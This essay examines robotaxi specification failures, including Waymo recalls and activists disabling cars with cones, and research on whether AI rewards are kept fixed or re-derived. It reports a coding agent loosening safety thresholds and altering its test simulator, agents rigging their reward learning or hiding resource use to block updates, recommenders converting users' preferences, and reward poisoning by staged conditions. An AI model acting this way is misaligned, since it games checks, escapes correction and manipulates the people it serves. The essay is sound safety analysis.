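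Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo responded that nobody was hurt and there was no collision on Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Hale counts 11 entries into closed lanes that led to the November recall.

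The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, the fault lay partly in its perception and partly in its rules, which should have kept the instruction in force until the officer changed it. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

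### Deliberate interference

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco deliberately made robotaxis fail, which nobody in the cases above was trying to do. Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposed the expansion of robotaxi services, discovered that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Waymo or Cruise car would make it stop until somebody removed the cone. Members posted videos of the trick and encouraged other people to copy it.

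The activists didn't need access to the software; they only had to notice how cautious it was. Stopping is sensible when an object lands on the bonnet by accident, because the object may be blocking a sensor or have come from a collision. But the same rule lets anyone take a car out of service by putting a cone there. Relaxing the rule would make the car more dangerous when there was a real hazard. Sending someone to remove the cone avoids that trade-off but takes staff time, which ran short in the blackout.

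Later interference was more destructive. A crowd surrounded a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024 and set it on fire, and protesters burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025. A driverless car that won't push through people can't drive away when they surround it. But these attacks are weaker evidence about the specification, because few people would want the car to do anything else, and arsonists can burn a parked car just as easily.

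The programmer Riley Walz described a 2025 prank in which he got about 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. Each order was ordinary, and each car did what its designers wanted. As in the blackout, the trouble came from the number of cars doing it at once, so a test of any single car would have found nothing wrong.

### Crashes per mile and the size of the fleet

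Waymo's main defence is its crash record. Potter reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles. These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on choosing a fair human benchmark. But the claimed reductions are so large that the cars could be considerably less safe than Waymo claims and still be safer than human drivers. However, NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

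Incidents also become more frequent as a fleet grows, even if the cars get no worse, as with the fault in Cruise's cars. The number of vehicles in the recalls rose by 46% between December 2025 and November 2026, though the recalls didn't all cover the same kinds of vehicle. News stories about Waymo could therefore become more common even if its rate of failure stayed constant or fell.

The crash figures leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as passing a school bus without hitting anyone or blocking a street in a blackout. A fleet can also have a low average crash rate even if its specification fails badly in rare conditions, such as a flood. If one mile in 10,000 takes place in conditions where a crash is 100 times as likely as usual, the overall crash rate rises by only about 1%.

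Fleet growth doesn't explain everything either. In the queue illustration, doubling the number of cars from 400 to 800 raised the number stuck from almost none to 400. Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistake in the same place, often on the same day. Five entered closed construction zones in Phoenix one day in April, seven in the Bay Area one day in May, and three near Burlingame one day in November. Human drivers make mistakes together too, as when other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin, but a single software release can give every car in a fleet the same new fault.

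### What the public records leave out

Waymo has not published the objective its cars optimise or the weights it gives to competing aims. As with Uber's and Cruise's rules, the recall filings show which aim the software ranked first in a particular situation, but not by how much. In all three filings from December 2025 to June 2026, Waymo left the cause-of-defect field blank, although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form.

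The records also rarely include how often the cars handled a situation without trouble. Waymo gave the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but there is no matching figure for stopped school buses, closed freeway lanes or police officers directing traffic. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate before and after a repair.

Smith argues that after each incident Waymo should explain what happened and why, what it doesn't yet know, and when it has put its remedies in place. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks how many other problems Waymo has handled with quick fixes that never led to a recall or a news story. If there are many, the public record understates how often the specifications fail. It probably also overstates how often repairs fail, because nobody has a reason to write about a quick fix that works.

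## Whether to re-derive the reward or keep it fixed

After most of Waymo's reported failures, its engineers found that a rule worked badly in some condition and wrote a new one. This is re-derivation, which means inferring or writing a new reward for new conditions instead of keeping the old one. People can do it by hand between software releases, or a system can do it itself while it runs. Supporters argue that no objective written in advance covers everything people care about. Opponents worry that the system or an adversary can influence the process that updates the objective.

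### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several goods and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each good, but the goods compete for limited resources. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its proxy as far as possible. If this process converges, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot can always turn a little more of it into something the proxy counts.

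For example, suppose delivery robots and pedestrians share a narrow pavement for 10 hours a day. The robots get x hours to themselves and the pedestrians get y, with x + y at most 10. The value to the town is

$$V = \log_2 x + \log_2 y,$$

so doubling either good adds one point. At the start the robots have 2 hours and the pedestrians have 8, and V is 4. The proxy counts only deliveries, which increase with x. As the robots take more time, V rises to 4.64 at five hours each. It is back to 4 when the pedestrians have two hours left and close to zero when they have six minutes. After that, V drops by almost a point each time their remaining time halves, and it has no lower limit.

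Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved exactly when such a collapse must happen. Pushing any good far enough in either direction must make the situation impossible or bad. (Formally, for any given value, the feasible states with at least that total value must form a closed and bounded set.) The lowest possible level of some neglected good must also be low enough. If the town reserves one hour for pedestrians, V can't fall below 3.17. If the town's value were x + y, every division of the 10 hours would be worth 10, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

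The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives a total of 20, while putting everything into revenue and engagement gives about 14, if no amount can be negative. Whichever two of the four the designers put in the proxy, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

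### What updating achieves in the model

The remedy in the model is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and tells the robot to pursue the J goods that would currently add the most value per unit of resource. If the robot wastes nothing, small changes then increase total value. On the pavement, an extra hour is worth more to the robots as long as they have less than five. If the town checks after each hour is transferred, it can stop the robots at five hours each, the best possible division.

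The guarantee requires the robots to take hours from pedestrians slowly relative to how often someone checks. If they take seven hours before anyone checks, the pedestrians have one hour left and V has dropped to 3.17. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about waste. A robot could raise its proxy by destroying hours of walking time to gain a minute of deliveries, and the best guarantee against such a robot comes from switching it off immediately.

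Updating works here partly because people in the model see the whole state and know what every good is worth, including the goods they left out of the proxy. Their only difficulty is telling the robot this. A town that had never thought about pedestrians wouldn't know when to change the proxy.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general case against fixed objectives. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and agents that know their environment well enough to optimise those objectives fully. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could patch the reward against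 this trick once they knew about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

Their theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the designers' preferences a safe objective must contain. The limit is D/p bits. D is larger when optimising an arbitrary goal gives worse results compared with the level that counts as safe, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes. Much milder numbers give a different picture. On a scale where perfect performance is 1, suppose that 0.5 counts as safe, an arbitrary goal gives 0.01, and p is one in a million. The limit is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which any sizeable set of human comparisons would exceed. (Exceeding the limit doesn't make an objective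 safe.)

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or at most about others in the same known group. This is pessimistic, because people's preferences have a good deal of structure. Designers who accept the theorem can keep the objective and limit how strongly the agent optimises it. Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy, even one containing little information, can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough. They also suggest learning preferences during deployment as a possible remedy.

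### Contracts with gaps

Economists have long studied contracts that can't cover every event. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that people leave gaps in contracts because they make mistakes, because some terms are hard to enforce, and because thinking and drafting take time and effort. Designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons. When a flood or a new tax disrupts a contract, the parties can renegotiate, and by analogy designers should expect to revisit a reward when something unforeseen happens.

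The comparison with contracts supports updating the reward, but a supplier who gets an absurd instruction usually knows what the buyer was trying to achieve and can ask. An ordinary reward-maximiser follows its objective literally, so somebody else has to notice when the objective needs to change. Updating is also risky if the system can foresee it, because the system may find it worthwhile to influence the updates, just as a supplier who expects to renegotiate next year may first make the buyer dependent on it to get better terms.

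### Features that come apart

Some proposals would have the system detect when its objective no longer fits. In *18*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Stuart Armstrong discusses a system trained on pictures of people. The pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, the others have "sad", and the reward goes to the happy pictures. Later the system becomes able to change the writing, and can produce a frowning face labelled "happy". Armstrong calls this splintering. Features that always occurred together no longer do, so a reward defined on the combination has no clear meaning when they occur separately.

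The same could happen to the delivery robot. In training, the recipient's phone confirms a delivery whenever the recipient has the parcel in hand. Then the town installs parcel lockers, and phones start confirming parcels that are still half a mile from the recipient's door. The training examples don't show whether a parcel in a locker counts as delivered.

Armstrong proposes that the system generate several candidate extensions of the old concept. It can then either ask people to choose one or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose a locker delivery is worth 100 points if the phone's confirmation is enough, but nothing if the parcel must reach the recipient's hands. A slower delivery to the door is worth 70 under either definition. A cautious robot delivers to the door until someone tells it that lockers are fine.

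An obvious objection is that the old cases fit an enormous number of extensions. Armstrong gives the example of pictures showing one handwritten digit above another identical one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could rely on any curve of either. Armstrong says new unlabelled pictures narrow the choice by showing which features actually vary separately.

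The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, presses the objection further. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want it high forever, or might want it high only until some unrelated computer record reaches a certain length, and low from then on. Both preferences fit everything the person has done so far. Once the record reaches that length, any gain under one preference is a loss under the other, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong replies that if the person really wanted the switch, that should have left some trace in their behaviour, and that without such a trace the system should ignore possibilities of this kind.

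This reply works well against artificial alternatives, such as the huge cancelling rewards on Skalse and Abate's slippery grid. It doesn't help much with the lockers, where both extensions are simple and each has something in its favour. Armstrong gives examples of both situations from physics. The concept of energy had one clear successor after relativity, whereas the old idea of heat and cold has two, temperature as physicists define it and how warm people feel. When there are two good successors, more evidence about the past won't settle which one to use, so people have to decide.

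Armstrong considers it mostly an experimental question whether the method will work. In the CoinRun experiment by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, the agent succeeded more often when a person chose between two candidate rewards. Two candidates are easy to show to a person, but a reward with 20 ambiguous features, each with two possible readings, can be extended in about a million ways, too many to show one by one.

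### Learning that the agent can steer

Asking people about the reward is safe only if the system can't choose their answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while pursuing it. It describes a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that the process assigns to each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations.

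The process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where μ ranges over the environments the agent might be in. Facts about the environment then settle the reward (or at least its probability), and the agent's history is only evidence about those facts. The process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function that it expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are still open to influence.

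Their example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines the reward. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so becoming a banker earns 10 points if the parent says "banker", while becoming a doctor earns 1 point if the parent says "doctor".

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
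|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal chance, independently | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case, a child who wants the most reward asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so lost the child a point whichever career turned out to be right, because 9 is still more than 1. The child accepts a sure loss, as measured by either career's reward, to end up with the easier career. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. A riggable process leads to one, either as it stands or after a suitable relabelling of its rewards.

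They also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Without an answer, it stayed half convinced it should be a banker, so it went straight for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, although it earned −0.1 by the reward it would have learned from asking.

Unriggable learning can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that its reward favours white is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

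Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward to something the agent's actions can't affect. An agent that must maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. The agent then has to estimate what would have happened without it, and designers have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues say a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

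This argument supports fixing how the system learns the reward, rather than the reward itself. An uninfluenceable process can still reach a completely different conclusion about the reward as evidence comes in. But once the process is fixed, a mistake in its definition of "asking" would be as permanent as a mistake in a fixed reward.

The results also depend on what the agent maximises. These agents pursue the reward they will eventually learn, so they have a reason to influence what they learn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot pursues only its current proxy, so it has no reason to steer towards an easier one, but if it could foresee updates it would have a reason to prevent them. In the pavement example, a robot that knew the town would stop it at five hours could deliver more by hiding how many hours it was using. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their solution requires people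 to remain able to change the proxy.

### When the system changes what people want

So far, we have assumed that people's preferences stay the same while the system learns about them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the reward function depends on a person's state of mind, which the system can alter.

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. After three steps, the total is +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings at the time he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

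Keeping Bob's original reward avoids this if the designers learned it before he encountered any conspiracy theories. If he already believed in them, the system will try to keep him believing, and will convert him back if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regular retraining doesn't necessarily help, because Bob, once converted, will say that he likes what he sees.

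A system that optimizes a fixed reward can also influence a person away from the preferences the reward records. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases, including a person's initial preferences, final preferences, and the preferences the person would have developed without the system. Each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one permits only policies that every possible version of the person prefers to having no system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. They also show that the question of which version of a person should count can't be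 settled mathematically, because the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome if the example were about something more worthwhile than conspiracy theories.

Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the system, and then updating is easier to defend. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, train language models on comparisons that people made at different times, giving older ones less weight. If a person at time t preferred answer a to answer b, the reward r for the present time T should make this loss small when added up over all the comparisons:

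$$-\gamma^{\,T-t-1}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}} .$$

The fraction is the probability of preferring a under the Bradley–Terry model. The factor γ is below 1, and at γ = 0.95 a comparison 20 steps older than the newest counts about 36% as much. In practice, they apply these weights to a method that trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Their theory allows preferences to change suddenly or gradually, as long as the total change stays within a known limit.

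In one test on simulated drift, the preferences moved gradually from typical American answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that weighted all the data equally. When preferences changed abruptly and late, the gap reached 20 percentage points. The discounted method did as well as the ordinary one when preferences didn't change.

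The method treats the newest preferences as the right ones. That makes sense if new information has changed people's minds, but in Bob's case it would make the trained system follow his conversion sooner. The dates on the comparisons don't show why an opinion changed.

### Staging the conditions for an update

If a system re-derives its own reward, an adversary can change that reward without touching the system's code. Suppose that when the delivery robot detects unfamiliar conditions, it collects ratings from passers-by for a week and uses them to reset its penalty for passing close to people. A rival courier firm pays a crowd to fill the market square for a week and rate every near miss as fine. The robot correctly detects that the crowd is unusual, and the ratings come from real people in the square, so it lowers its penalty and starts brushing past people all over town.

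Discounting old data makes it easier for an adversary to manipulate a re-derived reward. If each of 100 weeks supplies the same amount of data and the discount factor is γ = 0.95 per week, the latest ten weeks carry about 40% of the total weight. An adversary who controls the data from those ten weeks has about four times the influence they would have under equal weighting.

Uninfluenceable learning limits only the agent's own influence over the reward it learns, so outsiders can still manipulate that reward. They could, for instance, change what people say if the reward depends on it. Reward poisoning normally has to happen during training, but a system that relearns its reward after deployment gives attackers another chance.

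A fixed reward has the opposite weakness. An adversary can take as long as it needs to find a fault and then exploit it repeatedly, as activists did by putting cones on robotaxis. Updating the reward at least lets the owner fix the fault, though KataGo's developers and other researchers found that new attacks still worked after each repair.

Whether automatic updating is worthwhile depends partly on how often an adversary stages a shift to trigger an update. Suppose ten real shifts occur each year, updating gains 1 point in each, and each update based on a staged shift loses 5 points. Updating does more good than harm only if fewer than two staged shifts a year succeed. The owner can estimate the number of real shifts from past records, but the adversary decides how many to stage and may stage more once one succeeds.

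### Keeping the goal and re-deriving the proxy

Designers can avoid part of the dispute by fixing the outcomes they want and letting the reward change. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a reward as a means to certain outcomes, which they describe as expectations, each setting a limit on how often the robot should be in some set of states. For instance, "never enter lava" sets the frequency of lava states to zero.

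An example with two switches shows why the reward itself may not transfer. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mistaken each for the other. Any reward that looks right to the designer therefore makes the robot press the wrong switch. No single reward fits both the designer's beliefs and the actual environment, whereas the expectation (reach the safe state, avoid the unsafe one) applies to both. This differs from inverse reward design, which looks for one intended reward behind the written one.

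The robot with the table and the slippery floor shows how re-derivation could work. The designers expect the robot to reach the goal without touching anything. The penalty needed to achieve this rises with the chance of slipping, so a robot that measures how slippery the floor is can adjust its penalty to match. On a floor where no penalty per step of contact works, the robot has to detect this and either switch to a reward with memory or report that it can't do what the designers expect.

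This approach requires a good estimate of the new conditions and a correct list of expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose inferring the list from the written reward, using a model of what the designer believed, and then asking questions. They note that people may leave out states they think are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. Re-deriving the proxy can't restore an expectation that nobody mentioned. An adversary has less influence, because faking the conditions can change the points but not the goal. Still, someone who dried the floor while the robot was measuring it could make the penalty too small.

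### Updating offline, with review

Developers can also freeze the reward while the system runs and change it only between releases, after people have checked the new version. Developers do roughly this when they retrain a reward model between rounds, as does Waymo when it patches its software. The running system can't trigger an update by itself, and a reviewer might ask why a crowd suddenly appeared in the market square.

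Review takes time, so conditions mustn't change too much between updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has the same requirement, and a larger or more capable fleet makes it harder to meet. The owner also needs a safe way to operate the system during review, such as keeping it off roads where the old rule fails.

The reviewers need evidence free of the system's influence. Freezing the reward doesn't ensure this, because the next update may rely on data from people the system has been influencing for months, as happened with Bob. If developers repeatedly keep the versions that get good reviews, they may also select for systems that are good at getting good reviews. Comparisons from people who haven't used the system would help with the first problem. Keeping older data for reference would also help, although giving that data less weight has advantages when opinions really have changed.

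Review also does not guarantee that a repair will work. Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after engineers changed the software, and in at least one case the cause was different from the original one. Reviewers need tests that cover more than the incident that prompted the change, and a way to restore the earlier version.

### Acting cautiously until people decide

When a shift happens faster than anyone can review it, the system can keep several candidate rewards and avoid steps that would be hard to undo. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant booking a flight for its owner, Alice. The options cost $1 for a 9-hour flight, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually chose cheap ones. The $1 flight is best if an hour matters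 a ninth as much as a dollar, the $2 flight if they matter equally, the $6 flight if an hour matters twice as much, and the $9 flight if it matters nine times as much. The assistant should therefore treat all four flights as possible choices and ask her.

To decide when to stop and ask, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measure how much an action would reduce the agent's ability to do well under each candidate reward:

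$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\max\big(Q_R(s,\varnothing) - Q_R(s,a),\,0\big)\big].$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return under reward R after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent subtracts a multiple of this impact when it chooses each action, but not when it makes its plans. It can therefore start a plan with large consequences and pause just before the step that closes off other options. The assistant can compare flights and fill in Alice's details, but should wait for her answer before paying for a nonrefundable ticket.

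The true reward, or one close to it, has to be among the candidates. A wide range of candidates makes this more likely but makes the agent pause more often. A narrow range interrupts the agent less, but if both sources of information share a mistake, the agent may carry on without asking. For example, if Alice's statement and her past choices both ignored the risk of missing a connection, the assistant would find nothing to ask about.

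Somebody also has to answer, and the system has to be able to do nothing reasonably safely while it waits. A few minutes' delay does Alice little harm. In San Francisco, staying still would have been right for the Cruise car with a woman underneath it, but it was a poor choice for the Waymo cars that blocked streets during the blackout. Designers who rely on pausing therefore have to specify what the system should do while it waits, and that rule, like any other, can fail in new conditions.
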